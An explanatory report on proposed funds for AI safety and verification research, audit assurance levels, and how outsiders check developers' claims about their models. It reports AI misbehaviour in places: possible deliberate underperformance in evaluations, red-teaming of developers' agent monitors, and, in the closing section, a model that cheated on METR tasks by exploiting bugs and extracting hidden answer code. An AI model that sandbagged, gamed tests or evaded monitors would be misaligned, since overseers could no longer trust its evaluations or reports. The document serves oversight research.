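# Public funds for independent research on AI safety and verification

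## What a safety and verification fund would pay for

A safety and verification fund pools money and pays outside researchers to work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) and on ways to check what AI developers and states say about their systems. The money could come from governments, philanthropies, companies or a mixture. Scientists who met in Venice as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) called for a series of such funds in their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), and policy groups have made their own proposals.

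Verification matters because outsiders have little first-hand knowledge of frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. These companies test their own models, design their own safeguards and report on both. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. When a developer gives assessors more access, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence the timing, scope and publication of their findings. Governments have begun to ask for more. In late November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed four international guardrails for AI. One of them, listed in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, is that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.

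### One developer, three claims

Suppose that a frontier developer releases a new model and makes three claims about it:

- The threshold claim: in tests, the model stayed below the level of ability that the developer counts as dangerous.
- The safeguards claim: the protections that the developer built around the model are switched on.
- The compute claim: the training run used no more computing power than the developer declared.

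The developer is invented, but real companies publish a lot of similar material. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* the written protocols in which leading companies commit to keeping their models' risks at an acceptable level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company assesses and reduces the risks of models covered by a California law and the European Union's AI Act. Such documents are the developer's own account, and what an outsider would need to confirm it varies greatly from claim to claim.

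The threshold claim depends on evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks, score its answers and compare the score with the threshold. The tasks might measure whether the model makes it easier for an attacker to cause real harm, whether determined users can break its safeguards, or whether it deceives the people who operate it. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists all three as subjects for testing.

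A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, but it can also mean that the evaluators failed to draw the ability out, a known problem that the UK government's paper calls the "evaluation-capability gap". The model may also have held back, and Brundage and colleagues expect this strategic underperformance to become more likely as systems grow more capable. To judge the claim, an outsider would therefore want the tasks, the exact test conditions, every result including the unfavorable ones, and enough access to run the test again. Public documents rarely describe the conditions or let a reader tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad finding.

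Even a flawless evaluation measures only the model that the evaluators were given. The developer may have trained that model further since then, or may serve customers a different version, for innocent reasons such as cost. Someone has to establish whether the deployed model is the one that was tested, and that takes evidence about the developer's servers, which test scores don't contain. One benefit of better checking, according to *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), is that customers could know precisely which model they are dealing with.

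Checking the safeguards claim depends even more on evidence from the developer's own systems. Safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Evaluators can attack the filters and measure how often they work, but whether the filters are on today for every customer depends on how the company has configured its service. Brundage and colleagues point out that some customers receive versions with fewer guardrails, and that developers may use dangerous systems only inside the company, where tests of the public product would not reach them. The evidence would therefore have to include configuration records, a list of exceptions and repeated probes of the live service. Even an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want automated monitoring of the fast-changing parts alongside slower, deeper reviews.

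Compute means the chips and processing time that developers use to train and run AI models. For a training run, the usual measure is the total number of arithmetical operations:

total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of running time

If 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, work at 40 per cent of their peak for 60 days, they perform about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. To confirm such a figure, a checker needs reliable counts of chips and hours, some measure of how hard the chips worked, and assurance that no other chips took part. A second, undeclared data centre of the same size would double the true total without appearing in the first one's records, so even honest records from one site cannot settle the compute claim. States have an interest in the answer too, and IDAIS hopes that they will one day be able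 to verify each other's declarations of significant training runs.

### Audits and safety cases

An audit is an outside examination of a developer's claims, records and practices against a stated standard, and it covers more than an evaluation does. An auditor of the hypothetical developer might rerun some of the danger tests, read the configuration records, interview the engineers and ask who had the authority to delay the release. IDAIS calls for auditors to have access to a developer's staff, systems and records.

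Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that classify audits by how much they take on trust. At the lower levels the auditor relies on information from the company, and at the highest the auditor can rule out material deception. A low-level audit of the compute claim might accept the developer's log of chip hours and check the sums, while a top-level audit would have to rule out forgery of the log. The group places the best current practice at the first level and recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It judges that the third and fourth are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, and calls on philanthropists, governments and developers to fund the research that would make them so. The verification half of a fund would exist mainly to make possible the checks that people want but no one can yet perform.

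A safety case brings the separate pieces of evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers took an interest. IDAIS sets a higher standard for advanced AI by calling for a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. The two standards would lead to different documents, since an argument can be well structured and open to challenge without quantifying the risk.

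The invented developer's safety case might have three steps. First, the model cannot give serious help to someone building a weapon, because it scored below the threshold. Second, if the tests missed an ability, the safeguards would stop most of the dangerous answers. Third, the developer did not train a much stronger version after the tests, because the total compute matches the declared run. Setting out the steps makes their weaknesses easier to see. The third is weaker than it seems, because a short extra round of training can change a model's behaviour while adding very little compute. The second depends on the stated context. If the developer published the same model for anyone to download, users could run it without the filters, and that step would no longer hold.

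### What verification means here

Verification means establishing that a claim by a developer or a state is true without relying on its word. Brundage and colleagues use the term in nearly the same way, to mean confirming a specific claim, commitment or property, and give a training compute figure as an example. Evaluation produces a measurement, while verification checks whether a particular statement is true, such as whether a measurement was honest and concerned the right model. An audit normally includes both.

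Formal verification is an older technique from computer science with a confusingly similar name. Programmers write a specification, an exact statement of what a piece of code must do, and then prove mathematically that the code meets it for every permitted input. For example, if a routine is meant to end a conversation whenever a danger score rises above 0.9, they could prove that it ends any conversation that scores 0.95. The proof would not show whether dangerous conversations receive high scores, or whether the developer's servers run that routine, and the safeguards claim depends on both. The technique may still be useful inside the tools that checkers use. Harack observes that all parties can inspect a piece of checking code down to the byte and prove it correct for its purpose, but nobody can get such a guarantee about a human inspector, who may remember and repeat what he has seen.

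Secrecy makes verification hard. A developer does not want competitors to learn how it trains its models, and a state does not want a rival to find weak points in its industrial or military systems. The checker also needs to keep its tests secret, because a test of whether a model understands biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that sees the questions in advance can train its model to pass. Harack thinks existing methods of computing on private data are probably good enough to begin checking commercial models, but he would not trust them to protect state secrets against a determined effort by the United States or China. He estimates that a more complete system needs a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

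The proposed funds would pay for safety research as well as verification because a model could be dangerous even if all three claims were true. The developer might have set the threshold too high, or nobody might have thought of the right test. In a letter published at the end of November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute told the prime minister that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to the Reuters report *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* in The Straits Times. Better verification would confirm that a developer uses these techniques, but it would not improve them.

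### A fund beside a regulator, an institute and an auditor

A safety and verification fund would produce methods and people, such as a technique for estimating compute, a published account of how someone defeated that technique, and a few dozen researchers who know how to do the work. Other bodies would use them, and the fund itself would not judge any company. A regulator has legal powers to demand information, order changes and impose penalties. A government AI institute gives the state its own expertise and often tests models directly. An auditor examines a particular company, often for a fee from that company, and reports whether it meets a standard.

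In the example, a fund might pay a university group to build a tool that estimates training compute from chip records, and pay a second group to try to make the tool give wrong estimates. Some years later, an auditor uses the improved tool in the developer's data centre. Meanwhile, a government institute runs weapons-related tests, which the UK government thinks only governments can do because they require very sensitive knowledge. The regulator reads the findings and decides whether the developer has broken a rule.

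Real organisations do not always fit this distinction neatly, and the UK's AI Security Institute is a useful test case. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and transferred responsibility for it to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*). Under its founding paper, the institute was not a regulator, would take no responsibility for release decisions and would not certify any system as "safe". Plans that the government announced in October 2026 did not change this. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro that they contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on AI developers (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

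However, the AI Security Institute says it tests leading models before their public release, does its own research and also pays for research elsewhere. Its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project to universities and nonprofits in Britain and abroad. According to the institute's *Grants* page, shortlisted applicants refine their proposals with a "Research Sponsor" from the institute, and their results may be used in testing real models.

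One organisation can both fund research and test models, though these are different jobs. A university group with a Challenge Fund grant produces a method, and the institute's testers apply it. Housing the two together is practical because the people who choose the projects know what the testers lack. It also gives the institute influence over the questions that outsiders study. However, the institute sees unreleased models only under voluntary agreements with their developers. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* recounts reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. The minister later confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation. Its dependence on developers gives the institute some reason to avoid paying for research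 that would embarrass them, but this incentive is not evidence that it has ever done so.

The AI Security Institute also leads *The Alignment Project*, which is closer to a pooled fund. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, with backing from British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, philanthropies, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The institute's *Our priority research areas* asks applicants either to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions or to design systems that do not attempt them. A successful project might give the invented developer a better safeguard, but neither challenge covers verification, such as how an outsider would confirm that the developer had installed it.

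### Four questions for any fund

The Alignment Project takes money from companies whose models create part of the problem under study. Whether that matters depends on whether the research is independent, meaning that the funder doesn't control research questions, selection, access, methods or publication. Companies and governments can both fund research with full control over these or none.

A safety and verification fund would need to settle who decides which research to support, and how quickly. The timetable in the AI Security Institute's *How to apply* allowed one week between the closing date for the Alignment Project's first round and the results of the initial sift. That speed suits a fast-moving field but leaves little time for outside reviewers. A fund with many donors would also have to agree on whose reviewers to use.

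The research requires access to models, chips and records, and a fund can buy only some of it. Developers generally let evaluators put questions to a model and read the replies, Harack writes, but don't show them its training data or inner workings. A fund can buy chips on which to try out a method for the compute claim, but researchers can study the safeguards claim on a developer's servers only if the developer agrees or a law requires it.

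A fund has to decide who may use its results. If it publishes a test for dangerous behavior in AI models in full, developers can train their models to pass it, but if it shares the test only with the government that paid, other states have little reason to trust the results.

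## The proposals for a fund and how they differ

The best-known proposal is the call for "Global AI Safety and Verification Funds" that IDAIS issued in September 2024 after a three-day meeting in Venice. It leaves most of these questions open. Later proposals are narrower and more practical. Most concern one country or one kind of research, and some would not create a fund.

### The Venice statement

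The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the meeting. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing. Russell is at the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, is at Tsinghua University. The organisers' web page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists 33 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads Singapore's AI safety institute. Two signatories, Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, worked for companies that train AI models. The signatures did not commit any government or company to pay.

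The signatories want the funds to support basic safety research and "privacy-preserving and secure verification methods". In the near term, these methods would let a state check a developer's evaluation results and confirm that the protections described in its safety case are in place. Later, states might use them to check one another's claims. The statement lists independent audits, software such as audit trails, and mechanisms built into AI chips as possible routes. It also asks for international teams to develop the methods and try to break them, because a method that only one side has tested may not convince the other.

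The statement is ambiguous about who would pay. Its opening summary says that "a wide range of governments and philanthropists" should fund the research, to keep it independent. The detailed section says that "states, philanthropists, corporations and experts" should "enable" the research through the funds. Companies appear only here, and enabling research could mean giving money, access to models or computing time. The host's press release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), repeats the shorter list, which suggests that the organisers saw governments and philanthropies as the main funders. The Safe AI Forum, the nonprofit that supports the dialogues, takes no money from corporate AI labs.

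The signatories say almost nothing about how the funds would be governed. They do not describe a board, a formula for contributions, a way of choosing projects or a rule on publishing results. They call for "a series" of funds but do not explain whether each country would run its own or whether countries such as the United States and China would pay into the same one. Elsewhere in the statement, they propose an international body in which national AI safety authorities would agree on minimum precautions and might later set standards for verification. That body could plausibly oversee the funds, but the signatories do not connect the two.

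These gaps are unsurprising in a short text that Chinese and Western scientists drafted in about half of a three-day meeting. But they mean that either a treaty organisation with dozens of member states or a loose group of foundations with a shared list of research topics could claim to carry out the proposal.

### A third, or "a significant fraction"

Two versions of the Venice statement set different targets for the size of the funds. In the copy held by AGORA, Georgetown University's archive of AI policy documents, the funds should grow to "a significant fraction of global AI research and development expenditures". *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels's article in the magazine Noema, printed the recommendations with "a funding target amounting to a third of AI research and development".

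The two texts look like different drafts rather than one text with a misprint, because other passages differ too. The AGORA copy requires a safety case to be quantitative, while the Noema version requires it to demonstrate "a low probability of harm in a transparent, explainable manner". The AGORA copy also suggests "stipulating" that engineers have a duty to protect the public interest, where the Noema version has "mandating".

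The AGORA wording is probably the final one. AGORA's staff archived the statement as an adopted document, although they label their copy unofficial, while Gardels wrote when the meeting had "just concluded" and may have worked from an earlier draft. The 33 signatories could also have agreed more easily on a vague phrase than on a number. The host's press release gives no target, so it doesn't settle the matter. A target of a third was probably discussed in Venice but left out of the adopted text.

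The one-third figure was about a year old. In October 2023, shortly before the first international AI Safety Summit, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) set out measures for companies and governments in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that they asked both to devote at least a third of their AI research and development funding to safety and ethical use, and Mukherjee (2023) gave the same figure. *Science* published the final version of the paper in May 2024.

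A week after those reports, the first of the dialogues took place near Oxford. Its statement (IDAIS, 2023) called on leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI research and development spending to safety. It also called on governments to fund academic and nonprofit work on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". At least seven of the Science paper's authors, including Bengio, Hinton and Yao, later signed the Venice statement, and this overlap probably explains why the paper and the dialogues used the same figure. The Oxford statement does not explain why it chose a third.

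The Venice funds would also take much more control away from developers than the calls of 2023 would have, although both use the same fraction, a third. Under the Oxford statement, a developer that spends $9 billion a year on AI research and development would put at least $3 billion of this towards safety, but it could spend all of it on its own staff, who would answer to its own managers. Under the wording that Noema printed, independent funds would eventually control an amount equal to a third of AI research and development, and outsiders would do the work.

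A commitment to spend "a significant fraction" is easier to sign than one that names a percentage, but it is harder to enforce, because a government could say it had met the target whether it gave 2 per cent of its AI research budget or 30 per cent. Neither wording specifies which spending counts as AI research and development. A definition that included the chips companies buy for training runs would cover a far larger sum than one limited to researchers' salaries.

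### What employees and executives have asked for

Interest in verification grew in the summer of 2026 because of concerns about automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing their successors. On 28 July, employees of frontier developers published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,300 people signed it, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

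The Institute for Progress identifies three claims behind the letter: that the companies are close to fully automating their research, that this would be dangerous, and that the option to control the pace would be a good response. It finds some evidence for the first claim and says that the other two depend more on qualitative arguments. It also notes that the letter does not justify the claims in detail and that many policies would satisfy its request.

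A safety and verification fund is one of those policies, but the signatories do not specifically ask for one. "Support" could mean research money, diplomacy or legislation. They also address their request to one government, whereas IDAIS wanted money from many countries so that no single funder could control the research.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more specific appeal in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, which is mainly a promise of access. None of the steps is a fund, but a fund could help embedded evaluators get the reliable methods and pay they would still need.

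Amodei had earlier explained at the World Economic Forum why he thought a slowdown was so difficult. He said he would prefer more time but saw no easy way to make an enforceable agreement with geopolitical adversaries building the same technology (quoted in Tom Milton, *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, 2026). Verification research could address part of this problem by helping each side detect cheating, though it would not by itself make either side want an agreement.

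### A verification consortium in the United States

The Institute for Progress published the most detailed design in August 2026, as part of a set of 23 recommendations on automated AI research. It proposes an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC), a partnership between government, the AI industry and philanthropy that would turn early ideas about verification into working equipment. The think tank argues that no existing organisation is responsible for ensuring that verification technology is ready if governments suddenly need it.

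The think tank argues that the US government could probably enforce a limit on its own companies through the threat of legal action, but not on Chinese companies, so a purely domestic limit might put American developers at a disadvantage. An international agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or the shutdown of whole data centres, because nobody can yet check narrower promises. Better verification tools would allow agreements that restrict only the most dangerous activities. Without them, the think tank warns, "pacing" AI development could become a euphemism for pausing it.

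The technology might be useful even if governments never reach such an agreement. Companies could, for instance, prove to one another that none of them trains models on especially dangerous virology data, without revealing what data they do use. Companies would accept this precaution more readily if they could confirm that all their competitors had taken it too, since a company that takes it alone puts itself at a disadvantage.

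The consortium would first decide what it wants to verify and by when, then draw up a technical plan. It would give grants to research teams and arrange shared hardware, prize competitions and a pilot data centre. It would also advise American diplomats on what could realistically be checked under an agreement, and give frontier developers a place to discuss verification. The Institute for Progress wants the consortium to be able to conduct research as well as fund it, so its role would be broader than that of a grant-making fund. Its subject would be narrower than that of the Venice funds, because it would leave most safety research to others.

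The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, would lead the consortium jointly with industry. CAISI would also head the prize competitions and could appoint experts to judge them. In a separate recommendation, the think tank asks Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and to let it sign contracts with frontier developers for priority safety and security work. The government would pay the companies under these contracts, whereas a fund that collects contributions from industry would take in money from them. The $84 million is for CAISI as a whole, and the proposal does not give a total for the consortium.

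Industry's role is the consortium's main strength and its main weakness. Developers, chip designers and cloud companies own the equipment, know whether a new device would fit into it, and could lend hardware that few university groups can afford. But the same companies would help choose which of their activities the new tools could check, and they might favour tools that reassure customers, such as proof of which model is answering a question, over tools that could expose a secret training run. The consortium would pay teams to cheat and ask intelligence agencies to attack the equipment, which gives some protection against this, but the proposal doesn't specify voting rules or how CAISI and industry would settle a disagreement.

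The consortium could also operate without the government, as a philanthropic project. The Institute for Progress mentions this option but thinks government involvement will probably be crucial, for three reasons. The government may be the only body that can persuade rival developers to cooperate closely. It knows which claims American negotiators would need to verify. Its participation from the start would also give others more confidence that the technology will work. A philanthropic project might start sooner and would be less vulnerable to a change of administration, but its staff would have to guess what negotiators want.

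Two government research programmes would run alongside the consortium. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for risky technical projects, would build complete prototypes that let companies make verifiable claims about their computing power. The think tank cites Project Vela as a precedent, which DARPA's predecessor ran to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which mainly supports university research, would pay for the underlying science. The think tank wants the efforts to overlap because it considers the problem urgent enough to justify several attempts at once. The consortium would draw on industry engineers, DARPA on security specialists and the NSF on academics.

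Under the Institute for Progress's detailed proposal, a US agency and companies working with it would lead the consortium, while IDAIS wants international teams involved from the development stage. The Institute for Progress separately recommends that the US use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build technical capacity together.

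### A smaller programme in Britain

Milton's proposal for the UK is much cheaper. He wants the AI Security Institute to set up a verification team that would do its own research, fund and coordinate British groups, and act as the contact for international talks. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's authority on computer security, would supply expertise.

The programme could start without grants. The institute would first review existing verification projects and try to evade their checks, perhaps by disguising a training run as ordinary use of a finished model. It would also ask developers which tools they most want. It would then make early grants to companies, nonprofits and universities, possibly in partnership with philanthropies or the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government body that backs ambitious research. Finally, it would invite other governments and companies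 to joint experiments. Milton points to mock weapons inspections that Britain ran at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to learn whether inspectors could confirm compliance without seeing secrets. He suggests similar exercises in British data centres.

Milton estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million on technical verification research aimed at international coordination, and possibly as little as £5 million. He counts only about 15 full-time engineers in the field. On those figures, a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead. He also expects economic benefits, because every AI data centre might one day contain verification equipment and its suppliers could become valuable.

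Milton has a direct financial interest in the idea. He runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that develops verification technology, and openly says he is "talking our own book". One of the projects he wants the institute to review is Amodo's own, and the company could apply for the grants. His spending figures are estimates, and he benefits if the field looks neglected. The Institute for Progress gives a higher headcount than he does, but still barely 50 people by some optimistic measures. The two counts may include different kinds of work, but both are tiny, so the case for more money doesn't depend on Milton's numbers alone.

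A more practical difficulty is that the same institute would do verification research, choose which outside groups to fund and test what they produce. If its own team favoured a particular technique, the institute might judge groups working on a competing one unfairly. Separate panels for grants and testing would reduce this risk, though Milton's short proposal does not discuss them.

### Better coordination without a new fund

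*Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) questions whether a lack of money is the main problem. The Paris Peace Forum, which organises international cooperation projects, wrote the white paper with the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation. The paper covers research on how AI could help people break into computer systems, and draws on consultations with researchers and funders in ten countries.

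The white paper describes a gap between two established fields. Funders of AI safety tend to support research on how models behave, while funders of cybersecurity support the defence of computer networks. A project that spans both may fall outside every funder's remit. Researchers told the forum that reviewers often lacked the right mix of expertise, and that panels judged some work too practical for a research grant but not ready for a deployment grant. Several said they adapted their plans to the available funding instead of studying what they considered most important.

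Slow funding is another concern. An American philanthropy told the forum that it needed about five months, at best, to get from a call for proposals to payment. According to figures from AI safety institutes that the white paper cites, the length of hacking tasks that leading models could complete on their own was doubling every 4.7 months in early 2026. A researcher could therefore design a study around one generation of models and receive the money when a much more capable generation was already in use.

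The forum proposes a shared research roadmap, agreed on by funders and researchers. Each funder would keep its own budget and mandate but could see where the others were spending. The forum planned to present the first results in November 2026. Agreeing on a roadmap is quicker and cheaper than setting up a new institution, and no government has to give up control of its money. But a roadmap cannot make anyone pay for work that every funder would rather leave to someone else.

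The white paper also says that for every $400 invested each year in advancing AI capabilities, about $1 of philanthropic money goes to AI safety and security research. This ratio leaves out safety research funded by governments and companies, which makes the imbalance look larger. But the paper's notes compare "hundreds of billions" of dollars in investment with about $200 million in philanthropy, which would imply a ratio of at least 1,000 to one. The $400-to-$1 figure is therefore useful only as a rough sign of a large imbalance.

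The positions of the forum and IDAIS may be compatible. Research on AI-assisted hacking can draw on two groups of donors who already spend large sums, so coordination might achieve a lot. Verification research has so few teams that dividing the existing money better would achieve little. Even a larger fund could repeat the problem the forum describes if all its reviewers came from one discipline.

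The forum also shows how heavily researchers can depend on a single donor. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed a research fund that committed about $30 million to AI safety projects in nine months. When the exchange collapsed in 2022, grantees suddenly lost their support, and no other funder was ready to replace it. A pooled fund with many contributors would be less likely to disappear in this way, an advantage that a shared roadmap cannot offer.

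### United Nations proposals with a different purpose

The proposed Global Fund for AI differs in purpose from the Venice proposal, though the two sound similar. The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI recommended it in 2024, in the report *Governing AI for Humanity*, to help countries that lack the computing power, data and skills to benefit from the technology. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Financing the AI Triad* (2026) examines the similar problem of how poorer countries could move from passively adopting AI to adapting and creating it. It compares nine existing funds, including the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria and the Green Climate Fund.

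A capacity-building fund and a verification fund would measure success differently. With $10 million, the first might buy computing time for universities in several low-income countries and judge the result by what local researchers can do with it. The second might spend the same amount on two teams in rich countries if those teams had the best chance of producing a method that everyone could use. The aims overlap when researchers in poorer countries learn to test AI systems themselves, but money given for one aim does not automatically support the other.

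Finlay and Bogantes Zamora (2026), in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, make another UN proposal, a trust fund to help governments, researchers and civil society groups with less money take part in international talks on AI. Their model is the fund that supports participation in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. They also want independent tests of new AI systems before release, but the trust fund would not pay for research into how to do those tests. It could still affect verification indirectly by giving more countries a say in which tests and standards they accept.

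The table compares the proposals as their authors describe them.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Sum | What the money would support | Who would decide | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS funds | Governments and philanthropies; role of companies unclear | "A significant fraction" of global AI research and development spending | Safety research and verification methods | Not specified | Call by individual signatories, 2024 |
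| AI Verification Consortium (Institute for Progress) | US government, industry and philanthropies | No total given | Verification research, equipment and pilots | CAISI and industry jointly; a philanthropic version is possible | Recommendation, August 2026 |
| DARPA and NSF programmes (Institute for Progress) | US government | No total given | Prototypes at DARPA; basic science at the NSF | Each agency | Recommendation, August 2026 |
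| UK verification programme (Milton) | UK government, perhaps with philanthropies | £10 million suggested for a first project | Research team, grants and joint experiments | AI Security Institute, perhaps with partners | Proposal by a company head, 2026 |
| Shared roadmap (Paris Peace Forum) | Existing funders, from their own budgets | No new pooled money | Research on AI and cybersecurity | Each funder, guided by common priorities | First results planned for November 2026 |
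| UN Global Fund for AI | Public and private donors | Not settled | AI capacity in poorer countries | An independent governing structure | Recommendation, 2024 |
| UN participation fund (Finlay and Bogantes Zamora) | Not specified | Not specified | Attendance at international talks | Not specified | Proposal, September 2026 |

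## Checking a developer's claims about its model

An outside team checking the invented developer's claims about thresholds and safeguards needs access to the model, records and employees. It also needs the time and computing power to use that access, and the freedom to publish its findings. Companies began to grant more of this in 2026. Two METR investigations, one of a single model and one of an incident, give a good idea of how much outsiders can now establish.

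### From queries to weights

With query access, the most basic kind, the team sends the model questions and scores the replies, much as a paying customer could. If the model gives working instructions for an attack, the team has shown that the model can produce them and that its safeguards failed. A refusal is harder to interpret, because a filter may have blocked an answer the model could have given.

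A developer can remove this ambiguity by supplying a version without safeguards. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided both the final model and a "railfree" version. Testing a version without safeguards gives a better picture of what the model can do, which is what the threshold claim is about. Comparing the two versions shows how much the safeguards prevent, but only for the attacks the testers thought of. Even without safeguards, a model's failure at a task does not prove that it lacks the ability.

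Leading models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI gave METR this text in raw form. Evaluators may learn from it why a model failed, whether it identified the task as a test, or whether it reached the right answer by a forbidden shortcut. A developer would make this evidence unreliable if it trained its model to produce innocent-looking reasoning, so METR counts OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought as a good safety practice.

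The deepest access is to a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour. With the weights, a team can examine the calculations inside the model as it answers, or train it further to bring out hidden abilities. Both methods make deliberate underperformance easier to detect, but researchers can still interpret only part of what happens inside a model.

Developers guard the weights closely because a thief could run the model without its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or in secure computing environments, which would also stop the developer from seeing the test questions. The software group OpenMined has tried such an environment with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

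### Whether customers get the same model

These checks cover only the copy the team received. To find out whether customers use the same one, the team can send a large set of questions to both the tested model and the public service, then compare how often each gives particular answers. If, over thousands of queries, the tested model opens its reply to some question with "Yes" 62 per cent of the time and the public service does so 41 per cent of the time, the two systems differ in some way.

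A mismatch does not show what changed, because a new filter or a change in the hidden instructions that accompany each query could alter the replies while the model stayed the same. A match isn't conclusive either, because the developer could have changed how the model responds to a few rare requests. The comparison also misses versions of the model for particular customers or for internal use. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to use signatures in their second level of audit. At the fourth level, the computing hardware itself would supply evidence of what it was running.

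### Records, staff and working conditions

Reviewers can find weak arguments by reading a developer's documents, even without access to the model. Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026 that discussed the dangers of automated AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that the company had not adequately supported its case. The company's evidence included a survey about how people used the model, and the reviewers criticised its sample size, wording and coarse questions. METR (2026) also read the unredacted text of a separate report on sabotage by AI models and judged whether Anthropic had good reasons for what it removed from the public version.

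Outsiders can check the safeguards claim by attacking the company's internal defences. METR lists two such exercises in 2026, each about three weeks long. In March a METR employee tested part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities that no customer could have found.

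Interviews help auditors learn whether employees follow the written procedures, but a company can hide awkward records or people from them. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and random sampling of logs. They also want auditors to draw unfavorable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

Some evidence is secret for national security reasons. Export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain technical information, and Brundage and colleagues think the most demanding audits may require security clearances. This could be awkward for an international fund, because a team that several countries trust might include people whom the host country won't clear.

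The table summarises Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels. They offer the cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What could escape them | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; queries, chain of thought, filters on or off, written statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
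| 2 (moderate) | Months at least; some view inside the model, sample logs, safety case, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas that the auditors did not sample; secret models | $1 million or more |
| 3 (high) | Several years; weights, training data and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undeclared training runs | Collusion; tampering with monitoring systems or chips | Several million dollars a year |
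| 4 (very high) | Continuous; surprise inspections and physical tests of chips | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 the group thought the second level could be ready by mid-2026. If large investments began soon, it thought the third could be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027. By these criteria, a first-level audit could give reasonable evidence for the threshold claim, but the safeguards claim needs at least a second-level audit.

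### A measurement with three results

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 illustrates how uncertain even a careful evaluation can be. The evaluators set the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. They wanted to estimate its "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR does this by fitting a curve to the successes and failures:

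chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the horizon, and k determines how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half. Results on long tasks strongly influence h because capable models start to fail there.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run on the same set-up.

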